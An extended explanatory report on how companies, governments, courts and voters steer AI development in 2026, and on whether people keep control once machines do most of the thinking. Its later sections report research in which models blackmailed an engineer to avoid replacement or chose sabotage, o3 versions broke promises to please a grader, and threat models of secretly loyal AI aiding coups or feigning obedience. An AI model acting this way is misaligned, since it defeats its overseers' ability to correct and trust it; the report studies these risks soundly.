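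Anthropic's written terms are more generous, but redactions still removed most of the strongest evidence from METR's first report on how far AI speeds up the company's research. Other evaluators get less generous terms. SecureBio, which is checking Anthropic's work on biological weapons, needs approval to publish. The companies also choose their evaluators, and some pay them. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic lists independence among its requirements and says evaluators should hold no shares in the company they assess. But Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the company pays Accenture to evaluate it, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

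These evaluators can warn directors, employees, customers and governments about a danger, but they cannot stop a training run, so their influence depends on whether anyone they warn acts.

### Could a company stop?

In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei argued that stopping AI development, or even slowing it much, was untenable. *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity* (Kahn, 2026) covered the essay. Amodei argued that the method for building powerful AI is so simple that if one company did not use it, others would do so almost as quickly, and that if every company in the democracies stopped, authoritarian countries would carry on. He hoped to gain time by denying China advanced chips.

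By September Amodei wanted to slow down, but he committed Anthropic to taking only one of his three steps on its own, giving evaluators access. Limits on the pace of research would have to cover the whole industry. Elon Musk also endorsed the plan, but he said research was unlikely to slow and companies could instead keep new capabilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Companies could then still use an unreleased model to build the next one.

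In November Amodei added that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be made safe. Zvi Mowshowitz objects that Amodei doesn't explain how the company would recognize this or why it would then act. Anthropic had made a more definite promise in its first safety policy, in 2023, to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models' abilities. In February 2026 it replaced that commitment with regular risk reports and nonbinding goals, according to *The Trillion-Dollar Pause*. Anthropic raised $30 billion from investors the same month. The timing doesn't prove that investors asked for the change, but keeping the promise would have made Anthropic a riskier investment.

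If companies are only racers, one that slows should lose ground and others should take its place. Anthropic's experience in 2022 partly fits this, because the company could not prevent the race but survived its own delay. OpenAI's admission that an 11-day pause made it less competitive also fits. So does Anthropic's business plan, which according to Mowshowitz depends on self-improving AI because the company expects to lose to its rivals without it. The lag of open models behind closed ones suggests that one company's exit would achieve little. If every developer of closed models stopped today, the makers of open models might reach the present frontier in about four months, or somewhat longer without better models to copy. If only one developer stopped, the delay would be shorter.

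If companies can steer AI, rivals should sometimes copy a leader's restraint instead of exploiting it, and they have done so at least twice. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* recounts that other leading developers wrote safety policies after Anthropic published the first in 2023. OpenAI also followed Anthropic in giving evaluators access. But OpenAI's evaluators got less access than Altman had promised, and Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025 without first setting out the next level of safeguards in the detail it had promised. Companies have copied and kept the practices that required little sacrifice, while Anthropic's pledge to pause, which could have put it behind its rivals, lasted less than three years.

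Investors could change the pace of AI progress more than any one developer could. Clark (2025), in *Import AI 431*, saw no technical obstacle to further progress "as long as we give it the resources it needs", and the largest buyers of chips supply most of those resources. If computing power per dollar keeps growing by 49% a year and these buyers hold their spending at $770 billion in 2027 instead of raising it to $1 trillion, they would get 1.49 times as much computing as in 2026 instead of 1.94 times. They would end the year nearly five months behind plan. The buyers could hold back without any agreement if they all came to believe that the spending would no longer earn its money back. A fall in the stock market could convince them of this, even if nobody had decided to slow AI down.

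## How governments, courts and voters steer AI now

Companies can build AI only if they have chips, land, electricity and customers, and governments can withhold all of these. In 2026 several governments did so. Most of their decisions changed where companies build AI, who may use it or who checks it, and few tried to change how fast it improves.

### American chips and Chinese developers

The United States began restricting exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and has changed course several times since. Nvidia designed slower chips that stayed just within the limits, and a year later the government banned those too. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, an older but still powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. A rule in the Federal Register (2026) made this official in January and directed officials to judge each application on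 its merits instead of presuming denial. Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026) lists the conditions, which included a 25% tariff and a cap on Chinese sales at half the number of chips sold in the United States.

By May 2026, U.S. officials had licensed 879,868 H200s and similar AMD chips for companies with Chinese links, according to a congressional report covered in Báo Quảng Ninh's *Mỹ chưa cần siết thêm hạn chế xuất khẩu chip Nvidia* (2026). If each chip is roughly equal to one H100, together they have nearly 60% of the computing capacity of Colossus 2. Three people told The Information that the head of the export-control bureau had pressed his staff to approve sales faster (*U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*).

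In November the government also restricted Chinese companies from renting American chips in other countries' data centers, which they could do to avoid the earlier limits. According to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), exporters now need a license if a data center will give Chinese companies access to more computing power than about 750 H100s provide. Running at half their top 8-bit speed, 750 H100s could repeat the training of DeepSeek's R1 in about two months, but a run a hundred times larger would take about 17 years. The rule therefore allows small projects but makes it hard to rent enough chips to train a leading model. According to Johnson's *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (2026), the rule also requires licenses for most sales to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because the Commerce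 Secretary thinks buyers there are unusually likely to pass chips on.

The new rule probably won't slow AI much overall. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that it could cost Nvidia $44 billion to $62 billion in data center revenue next year. But Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said so many other customers were waiting for its newest chips that total revenue would not suffer, according to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026). If she is right, Nvidia will sell just as many chips, but to different customers.

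It is harder to tell how much export controls have held back Chinese developers. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said in 2024 that his company's problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that the United States had about three quarters of the computing power in known AI supercomputers, and China about 15%. Yet the best Chinese models have stayed only months behind the best American ones, with help from efficient methods, rented chips and distillation. Since distillation helps more with catching up than with overtaking, the controls may mainly keep China from taking the lead.

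The United States also uses its export controls as a bargaining tool. In November 2025 it suspended for a year a rule that extended them to subsidiaries of blacklisted companies. In return, China suspended new limits on exports of rare earths, metals that many electronics makers need (Squire Patton Boggs, *BIS Issues One Year Suspension of Affiliates Rule Expansion*, 2025). Controls that a government is willing to trade away are unlikely to stay in place for decades.

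### China's bet on its own chips

Beijing withheld approval for large-scale imports of Nvidia's H200 chips, which shows that rivals in the AI race don't always take whatever would make them faster. In November, about 600,000 of the chips were stuck in Hong Kong, and several big Chinese internet companies had received only about 10,000 each. By mid-November Nvidia had stopped shipping them, without giving a reason.

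China's government wants its companies to buy slower Chinese processors, giving up computing power now so that it will depend less on the United States later. The decision shows that a government can hold its own companies back for a time, against their wishes, while a rival pulls ahead. That is true even if the policy is just a more patient way to race, as Vinge or the Mechanize founders could argue.

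The government is also paying for the alternative through a national chip fund, set up in 2024, that has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion). The "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 calls for smart devices and AI agents to reach more than 90% adoption by 2030. China is thus trying to speed up adoption, the stage that Narayanan and Kapoor expect to be slowest.

China's rules on AI models mainly govern their output. Since August 2023, companies that offer chatbots to the public have had to ensure that the output upholds "core socialist values". If a chatbot could sway public opinion, its provider must also pass a security assessment and register its algorithm. The rules shape the AI that Chinese people use, but they exempt models that a company develops without offering them to the public, so a laboratory can train a far more capable model without breaking them.

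### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "super intelligence" to mean all AI. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and for hacking, have an internal team and then an outside auditor check that the monitoring works, and have an independent committee of its board oversee the results. The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

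On 3 December the White House announced dates. According to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed to form the internal team and hire the auditor by 31 December. They also committed to having minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have the board committee meet by then. The auditors could start work a month before the companies settle the standards.

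The Accord may give directors and auditors somewhat more control over how companies handle dangerous models, but a company could meet every deadline and still train new models as fast as it liked. The Accord may have a larger effect later because, according to its text, it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump has also created a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials, which is due to report on AI's risks and opportunities around the start of February, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

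### The Pentagon and Anthropic

The year's sharpest conflict between a government and an AI company was over how the military could use Claude. In autumn 2025 the US Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, told Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, and that existing law had not anticipated the surveillance AI makes possible. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) notes that Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing these restrictions and could not directly see what the military did with Claude.

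On 24 February 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. If it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to comply. The threats were inconsistent, because they implied that the company was both a danger to national security and essential to it. Anthropic refused. Trump then ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth barred defense contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military.

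Two courts have since reached different results. In August Judge Rita Lin, in California, ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it. In September a federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., ruled two to one for the Pentagon in a separate case. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the cases involved different laws. The law Lin applied requires the supplier to have a bad motive. The appeals court held that, under the other law, it was enough that Claude might refuse to work during an operation. The Pentagon can therefore remove Claude from its systems and keep contractors from using it on defense work, but the ruling does not bar the rest of the government from using Claude, according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026).

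Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case in October. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, warning that developers will stop building in safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can get them blacklisted (MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* that it would probably grant the request, because it had reversed similar rulings for the government in three major cases since 2018.

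So far Anthropic has kept its two restrictions and lost a customer. Rather than drop his demand, Hegseth has given up a model whose "exquisite capabilities" he had praised. He told Anthropic that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If those vendors would accept his terms, Anthropic's refusal affects whose AI the military uses for surveillance or autonomous weapons, but not whether it uses AI for them. Neither side was trying to slow Claude's development.

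### Europe's delayed rules

The European Union's AI Act regulates AI mostly by what people use it for. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists nine forbidden practices, including social scoring and emotion recognition in workplaces. High-risk uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets credit, are legal but must meet safety requirements. Those requirements were due to take effect in August 2026, but in June the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI built into products such as toys and lifts, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

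The official reasons for the delay were that technical standards were late and member states had been slow to set up authorities. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because they left in place demands on high-risk systems that she considers excessive. But The Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) notes that a high-risk system already on the market when the rules take effect generally must comply only if its design later changes significantly. Some systems sold during the extra 16 months may therefore never have to comply.

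National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) stresses that the EU did not delay its rules for general-purpose models such as Claude and GPT. The EU AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations poses a systemic risk, and its developer must test it, secure it and report serious incidents. Developers may legally cross that threshold, which is ten times the level at which Scher and colleagues' treaty would forbid training.

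The European Commission gained the power to fine these developers on 2 August 2026. On 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information, some concerning the safety of advanced models and others addressed to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data (Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* (2026)). According to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026), the Commission can restrict a model or order its withdrawal in extreme cases, and it is building secure facilities to test models itself.

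An order to withdraw a model would remove it from the European market, but an American developer could go on improving it at home. Europe can influence such companies mainly because they want its customers. That gives Europe some control over how they test models and what they disclose, but much less over how fast they advance the technology.

### Towns against data centers

Local opposition has stopped more AI projects in the United States than any regulator has. In New Brunswick, New Jersey, more than 300 people crowded into a room built for 80, and the city council voted unanimously to keep a data center off a site once meant for a park. Jefferson Public Radio's *Inside the Box* (2026) describes the scene and reports that more than 300 cities, towns and counties have banned data centers or paused their construction. In July New York became the first state to stop issuing permits for data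 centers that draw 50 megawatts or more.

Data Center Watch's *Q1 2026* (2026) counted at least 75 projects, worth about $130 billion, that opponents blocked or delayed in the first three months of the year. Data Center Watch counted another 45, worth $68 billion, in the second quarter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026). The news site Heatmap, which counts only cancellations, found at least $260 billion worth by the end of September, half of them in the last three months, according to Random Lengths News' *Data Center Cancellations Surpass $260 Billion in 2026* (2026). About half of the projects that met local opposition this year were canceled.

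The largest technology companies expected to spend more than $800 billion on data centers and AI this year. Comparing $260 billion with that total exaggerates the damage, because companies would have spread the cost of a cancelled project over several years and can often build elsewhere. If opposition did remove a fifth of the new computing power that companies had planned, and new capacity kept growing 2.5-fold a year, they would fall only about three months behind.

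Most protesters object to noise, water use and higher electricity bills, and companies can deal with many of these complaints by moving or paying more. A bill that would make large data centers pay for their own grid upgrades passed a House committee in July by 52 votes to 0. Such laws would change where data centers go and who pays for them. AI would slow much more if so many places refused data centers that companies ran out of sites with enough power. In August, Heatmap's poll found that 75% of Americans would oppose a data center near their home. A year earlier, they were roughly evenly split.

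### Courts, schools and elections

Lawsuits have changed what companies do, but mostly in limited ways. In June 2025 a federal judge in California ruled that Anthropic could legally train AI on books it had bought, but could not keep a library of pirated ones. Anthropic agreed to destroy the pirated files and pay authors about $1.5 billion, which equals about eight days of its revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026. In November 2025 Character.AI, which makes companion chatbots, stopped letting under-18s hold open-ended conversations with them, after families of teenagers who had died by suicide sued and a judge refused to dismiss one of the cases.

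School districts have also restricted students' use of AI. In September 2026, Education Week reported that New York City had banned generative AI for elementary and middle school students and that Los Angeles had announced a moratorium for all students. These are the country's two largest school districts, but their decisions affect how children learn far more than they affect what AI companies build.

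The November 2026 midterm elections could matter more. Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills and children's use of chatbots. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI*, expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. The publication Transformer doubted that AI decided many votes outside some local races and ballot measures. But it noted that the AI industry's campaign groups did poorly while groups favoring safety rules did well, and judged strong legislation much more likely than before.

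These readings are compatible, because an issue can influence legislators without having influenced many voters. The campaign groups' records are weaker evidence than they look, since any group that backed the winning party's candidates does well in a landslide. A new law would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses. Congress can issue subpoenas without either, so the first effect may be that the public learns more about what the companies are doing.

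### What people tell pollsters

Polls consistently find support for slowing AI, but its size depends on the question. In 2023 the polling firm YouGov found that 58% to 61% of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it described the idea. The research group Rethink Priorities used somewhat more neutral wording and found 51% in support and 25% opposed. The 64% in the Future of Life Institute's poll wanted superintelligence to wait until scientists agree that it is safe. That condition is hard to object to, and respondents didn't have to say what they would give up to meet it.

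Given a choice, 80% of respondents to a 2025 survey by Gallup and the Special Competitive Studies Project wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly, while 9% preferred faster development with fewer rules. But most respondents also considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Legislators could cite the survey to support either strict rules or a faster race with China.

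None of these polls measured how much people care. Someone who tells a pollster that superintelligence should wait may still choose a candidate based on taxes or abortion. The fight over data centers suggests that people act when the harm is near where they live, and superintelligence has no local site that a town council can refuse.

### Do states control the companies or depend on them?

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, predicted in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that the US government would take charge of building superintelligence by 2027 or 2028. He reasoned that once officials understood its military importance, they would not leave it to startups, just as they would not have let startups build the atomic bomb. Hegseth's threat to use the Defense Production Act fits this prediction, and so do the chip rules, which overrode the interests of one of the world's most valuable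 companies.

The dispute with Anthropic also shows how much the government needs its suppliers. In March, weeks after Trump's order, the Pentagon was still using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran because the model was deeply embedded in military systems, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Immediately after the blacklisting, the department kept negotiating a contract with Anthropic and wrote that the two sides were "very close". By August the government was discussing how to use Anthropic's new Mythos model in sensitive work.

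A government has more power to forbid than to direct. It can stop a sale or cancel a contract with an order, but to improve a model it needs people who know how. If it seized a laboratory, the staff could resign, as OpenAI's staff threatened to do in 2023. It would also have to fund the work. The largest chip buyers plan about $770 billion in capital spending for 2026, not far below the roughly $900 billion that Congress authorized for defense.

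Neither obstacle makes a takeover impossible. The Manhattan Project relied on private companies such as DuPont to build and run its plants, and a government that guaranteed contracts and salaries might keep most of a laboratory's staff. The government would also depend less on any one company if several had equally good models, since officials could then replace one that refused. Hegseth was counting on this when he mentioned his other vendors.

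The reason for a government takeover would matter more than the takeover itself. Aschenbrenner wanted the government to step in so that the United States would reach superintelligence safely and ahead of China. A project with that aim would change who controls machine intelligence and could speed its arrival, much as Air Force money sped up numerical control. Officials could also use the same powers to slow AI down by limiting training at home. So far they have applied their strictest limits on computing power to a rival country's companies and have asked domestic companies to regulate themselves.

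## Would people still steer once machines do most of the thinking?

Governments and companies can steer AI in 2026 partly because machines still depend on people to build them, pay for them and check their work. Sutton expects people to lose control, because the fourth step of his argument is that the most intelligent things will gain resources and power over time. Kurzweil hopes this won't hurt us, because he expects the machines to inherit our values.

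### Does intelligence bring power?

Cleverer people often work for less clever ones. A child who inherits a fortune keeps it even though her trustee understands money far better, because a court can examine his accounts. Shareholders employ managers to run companies they couldn't run themselves. In July 1945 Leo Szilard and 69 other scientists from the atomic bomb project petitioned President Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused detailed terms of surrender. Their work had made the bomb possible, but the government owned the bomb and used it within weeks. Custom and law can also keep someone in a position long after the conditions that put him there have gone. Keller gives the example of the king of Thailand, whom it is still a crime to insult.

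Sometimes the more capable side has taken over. The sultans of Egypt bought enslaved boys, known as Mamluks, and trained them as elite soldiers. In 1250 a group of Mamluks killed the sultan, and Mamluks ruled the country for more than 250 years. The sultan's legal authority didn't protect him, because he had no other force strong enough to restrain them.

The trustee behaves because judges and accountants are about as able as he is, and because he can't overpower the police. Machines may be more able than the people who check them, and may be able to overpower the police. If only another AI can follow what an AI manager is doing, the owner has to trust the second AI, which may have the same faults as the first. Even small thefts would add up. If her managers secretly kept 1% of her wealth every year, she would lose half of it in 69 years.

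People may not outnumber the machines either. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, estimates that AI companies could probably afford to run millions or billions of copies of a human-level AI by 2030, if each copy used computing power as efficiently as a brain does.

Sutton's fourth step is therefore plausible for machines that pursue their own goals and that nobody can check. But a machine far more able than its owner could use all its ability on her behalf, and then she would gain the power. Sutton doesn't rule this out. When Patel suggested giving AI good values, as parents do with children, Sutton asked whether there are any values that everyone can agree on. He also warned against feeling entitled to control the future because humans were here first. These may be reasons to accept a loss of control, but they aren't evidence that it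 is inevitable.

People might also give up control on purpose. In late November 2026 critics accused Anthropic of planning to hand the future over to AI, and Amodei replied at length, as Mowshowitz recounts in *AI #196*. Mowshowitz opposes a handover, but a week later, in *AI #197*, he expected strong pressure towards one even if a superintelligence were aligned with what people want, because every known alternative looks worse in some way.

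### When nobody needs people's work

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that people could lose control without any machine or person seizing it. Markets, cultures and governments serve people fairly well today. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but the paper argues that a bigger reason is that none of these systems can run without human work.

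Workers earn wages and spend them, so companies make what workers want. Wages have been about 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending is around 70%. If machines do the work, the money will go to whoever owns them, and companies will make what those owners want. A firm that insists on human oversight will lose to one that doesn't, and young people will stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. In one simplified model, wages first rise, because people are still essential for the remaining tasks, and then collapse before automation is complete.

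The economy could do very well in the meantime. Suppose AI makes output ten times larger while wages fall from 60% of output to 3%. Total wages would halve. A tax that gave the public a tenth of the new output would more than make up for this, paying out as much as the entire old economy produced. But the tax would protect people from the market by making them more dependent on the state that set it, which Kulveit and his co-authors call shifting the burden.

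Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and have often granted schooling and political rights in return. Rulers who live on oil revenue need their citizens less, so they have more reason to neglect them, and they can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite. AI could put every government in that position. A strike by half of all workers costs a government 40% of its revenue if workers supply 80% of it, but only 2.5% if they supply 5%. AI could also replace police and soldiers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd, with machines built to obey.

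The cultural version of the argument is about which ideas spread. An idea that ruins the people who hold it usually dies out with their community, which limits how harmful a successful idea can be. That limit disappears if machines can produce, share and respond to ideas among themselves. A small example is Sydney, the moody and sometimes hostile character that Microsoft's Bing chatbot adopted in early 2023. People posted their conversations with it, the posts became training data, and a short prompt could later bring out similar behavior in a model from Meta.

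Retired people are good evidence against the argument about states. They do little paid work, yet most rich democracies pay them large pensions and politicians compete for their votes. Kulveit and his colleagues could answer that pensioners are protected by workers who expect to retire one day, and by soldiers and police who have parents of their own. They could add that if nobody worked, there would be no workers, soldiers or police left to protect everyone else.

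Norway is another partial counterexample. It found oil in 1969 and has remained one of the world's most democratic countries. But it was a stable democracy before then, and it still needs its citizens' work and taxes. Norway suggests that good institutions can survive a windfall if people build them first, though nobody has tried this in a country where human work produces almost none of the income.

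Jedlička points out that scenarios of gradual disempowerment assume uninterrupted progress in AI. Voters who saw their wages collapse might interrupt it, much as towns have blocked data centers. Kulveit and his co-authors expect companies to use their growing wealth to influence voters and legislators before that happens, and expect countries that hold back to fall behind. Like other arguments from competition, the argument about falling behind is much weaker if countries can agree on limits.

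Honest AI advisers could at least warn people early. A voter's adviser might give her excellent advice on keeping her influence, but it couldn't make the government need her taxes again. People as a whole could lose control even if each AI did exactly what its user asked, so Kulveit and his co-authors think making individual AIs obedient is not enough. They propose tracking the danger, for example by measuring AI's share of the economy and how many major corporate decisions AI makes, but they say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping it.

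### When a few people no longer need the rest

Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and workers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. In 2023 OpenAI's staff got Altman reinstated by threatening to leave, and a company whose staff were AIs might have nobody to make such a threat. Forethought argues that AI could let a very small group, or one person, take over even an established democracy. It describes three ways this could happen:

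- **Open loyalty.** A government replaces soldiers or officials with machines that obey its leader. For example, a country facing a dangerous rival might rush to deploy robots trained to follow both the law and the head of state, without settling which comes first when the two conflict.
- **Secret loyalty.** The head of an AI company has its AI researchers build a hidden allegiance into the next generation of models. Those models pass it on to their successors, and some eventually run military systems.
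- **Exclusive access.** A few executives or officials keep the best models to themselves and use them to design weapons, plan strategy or hack into an army's robots.

All of these require AI far more capable than today's, and the first two also require governments or armies to rely on it. An army would test its robots before trusting them, though secret loyalties might be hard to find, especially if the company understood the technology much better than the testers. Exclusive access gives a group less of an advantage while rival companies are only months behind. Forethought replies that the leading company could pull far ahead once AI does most AI research.

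Buying military AI from several suppliers would give only limited protection against a coup. If three suppliers each had an independent 10% chance of selling secretly disloyal systems, there would be only a 0.1% chance that all three did, but a 27% chance that at least one did. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces could not intervene, so the loyal systems would have to be able to stop the disloyal ones quickly.

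Another safeguard is to train AI to refuse illegal orders and to reject attempts to insert secret loyalties. Governments may not want to buy such AI. The Pentagon, for example, blacklisted Anthropic after the company refused to drop its limits on military use. An army has good reasons to want equipment that works on command, but an AI that never refuses would also obey the leader of a coup.

Making AI more obedient therefore doesn't remove this danger. If AIs only appeared obedient, they might help a small group take power and then take it for themselves. Anyone planning a coup should fear this too, but an ambitious leader could easily underestimate the risk.

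### Could anyone fix values for millions of years?

In *AGI and Lock-in* (2022), Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued that AGI would make it technically feasible to preserve a set of values, and an institution that pursued them, for millions or even trillions of years. They did not claim that this was likely.

Human rulers die, their successors want different things, and their officials misunderstand them or rebel. An AI doesn't age, and engineers can keep exact copies of it. Suppose an institution stores five copies of its founding values, each with an independent 1% chance of becoming corrupted in a given period, and repairs them by majority vote. The vote goes wrong only if at least three copies are corrupted in the same period, and the chance of that is about one in 100,000. More copies would lower it further. AIs that shared those values could also do the work of the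 officials and soldiers who might otherwise rebel.

Majority voting among copies protects against random damage but not against a mistake in the original, which every copy would share. Founders also can't foresee every situation, so later AIs would have to interpret what the founders meant, and their interpretations might drift. Finnveden and his co-authors reply that advanced AIs could understand complicated values well, and that an institution could check new decisions against preserved versions of earlier AIs.

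Rivals are a bigger obstacle to a lasting order. The Tokugawa shoguns kept Japan's political order largely unchanged for about 250 years, partly by limiting contact with foreigners. They lost power within 15 years of American warships arriving in 1853. An order meant to last for millions of years would need to dominate or bind every possible rival, which would make it close to what Bostrom calls a singleton.

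Such lifespans also require extraordinary reliability. A government with a 1 in 1,000 chance of falling each year has an even chance of lasting about 700 years. For an even chance of lasting a million years, its yearly risk would have to be about 1 in 1.4 million, and nobody could test in advance whether it was that low. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, has argued that AI could make societies stable for billions of years. But in *Weak point in “most important century”*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he calls this one of the two weakest points of his case and describes his main discussion of it as "pretty hand-wavy".

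Much shorter periods would still matter to everyone alive. The US Constitution, drafted in 1787, gives each state the same number of senators and prohibits taking away a state's equal vote without its consent. The rule still stands nearly 240 years later, although California has more than 60 times as many people as Wyoming. It has lasted even without machines to defend it because the states that benefit can block a change.

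### Can people pass their values on?

If machines reliably shared people's values, people would have much less to fear from losing control. Some researchers have become more hopeful because language models learn from huge amounts of human writing. In Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, the researcher Adrià Garriga-Alonso says such models understand human values "fairly innately". David Dalrymple, a program director at a British research agency, lowered his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%. But a model can understand a value without acting on it.

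Anthropic tested ways of closing that gap. It had found that in a fictional office, models given a goal and told they were about to be replaced sometimes blackmailed an engineer to prevent the replacement. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) trained versions of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4, on different kinds of examples and measured how often each version chose blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime.

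Without extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time. Training it on about 10,000 examples of an AI behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate only to 15%. When the examples also included the AI's ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3%. The most efficient method used conversations in which a person faced the dilemma and the AI gave thoughtful advice. This cut misbehavior to about zero with a small fraction of the text, even though the conversations never showed the AI resisting temptation itself. It also improved the model's results on a broader set of tests, which training directly on the dilemmas had not done.

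Training on stories also helped. Kutasov and his colleagues trained a model on fiction about well-behaved AIs and on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%. In a related experiment, the benefits of such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning aimed at making the model harmless. The researchers warn that their methods would not stop a model from learning to cheat if its training rewarded cheating.

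These results leave open whose values the models will inherit. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same alignment training, which teaches models to behave as their developers intend. The models still adopted different values, depending on which documents about their intended behavior they had been trained on beforehand. Whoever writes those documents has a great deal of influence, and at present a few companies write them.

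*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, is less encouraging. During reinforcement learning, an automatic grader scores a model's work, and a model can earn high scores either by doing what its developers want or by working out what the grader rewards. Both usually lead to the same behavior. To tell them apart, the researchers trained two copies of a model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders prefer honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Each then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task.

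| Version of OpenAI's o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded finishing | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points, so the later version depended much more on what it had learned about the grader. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't show how OpenAI's released o3 behaves. But they reveal a problem with passing on values by rewarding good behavior. A model that behaves well to please its grader may stop when people can no longer grade it, as would happen after the transition.

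In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Jack Lindsey of Anthropic wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reported that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor. *Teaching Claude Why* found that some methods carry over to new situations and others don't, which is consistent with Lindsey's account. Researchers can improve the methods while they can still recognize failures, but nobody has shown that any method works on machines much more capable than the people testing them.

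### Would merging with machines help?

Kurzweil expects the machines to keep our values because they will be part of us. If people merged with machines, an economy that needed these enhanced people would still have a reason to serve them. But a company would still have to build and train the machine part, whose goals might differ from the user's.

If the machine part of a person's thinking doubles every year, as Kurzweil forecasts, the biological part will do only about a thousandth of the thinking ten years after the machine part overtakes it. The person's original values would then survive only if the machine part had adopted them or deferred to them.

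Sutton sees a similar danger for digital minds that absorb knowledge from one another. That knowledge could contain viruses or hidden goals, and he warns that "you can lose your mind this way." A person who downloaded a skill would run the same risk. Merger could therefore let a company or government directly change what people want, which would give it more complete control than any ruler has had.

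### Is it better to steer before the transition?

People may have more ways to influence AI before the transition than after it. Engineers can resign, workers can strike and soldiers can refuse orders, but this gives them influence only while somebody needs their work. Early choices can also last. Keller observes that Britain's colonies were all bound to become independent, but that the different ways they did so had lasting consequences. Americans made freedom of speech a priority in the 1780s, and he thinks the United States still protects it more strongly than any comparable country.

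Waiting has an advantage too, because people will know more later. Suppose that voters choosing between two rules for AI have a 60% chance of picking the better one today, and would have a 90% chance in twenty years if they still had a say. If they no longer had a say, the better rule would have a 50% chance of being adopted. They should choose now only if their chance of still having a say is below 25%, the point at which waiting also gives a 60% chance of getting the better rule (0.25 × 90% + 0.75 × 50%).

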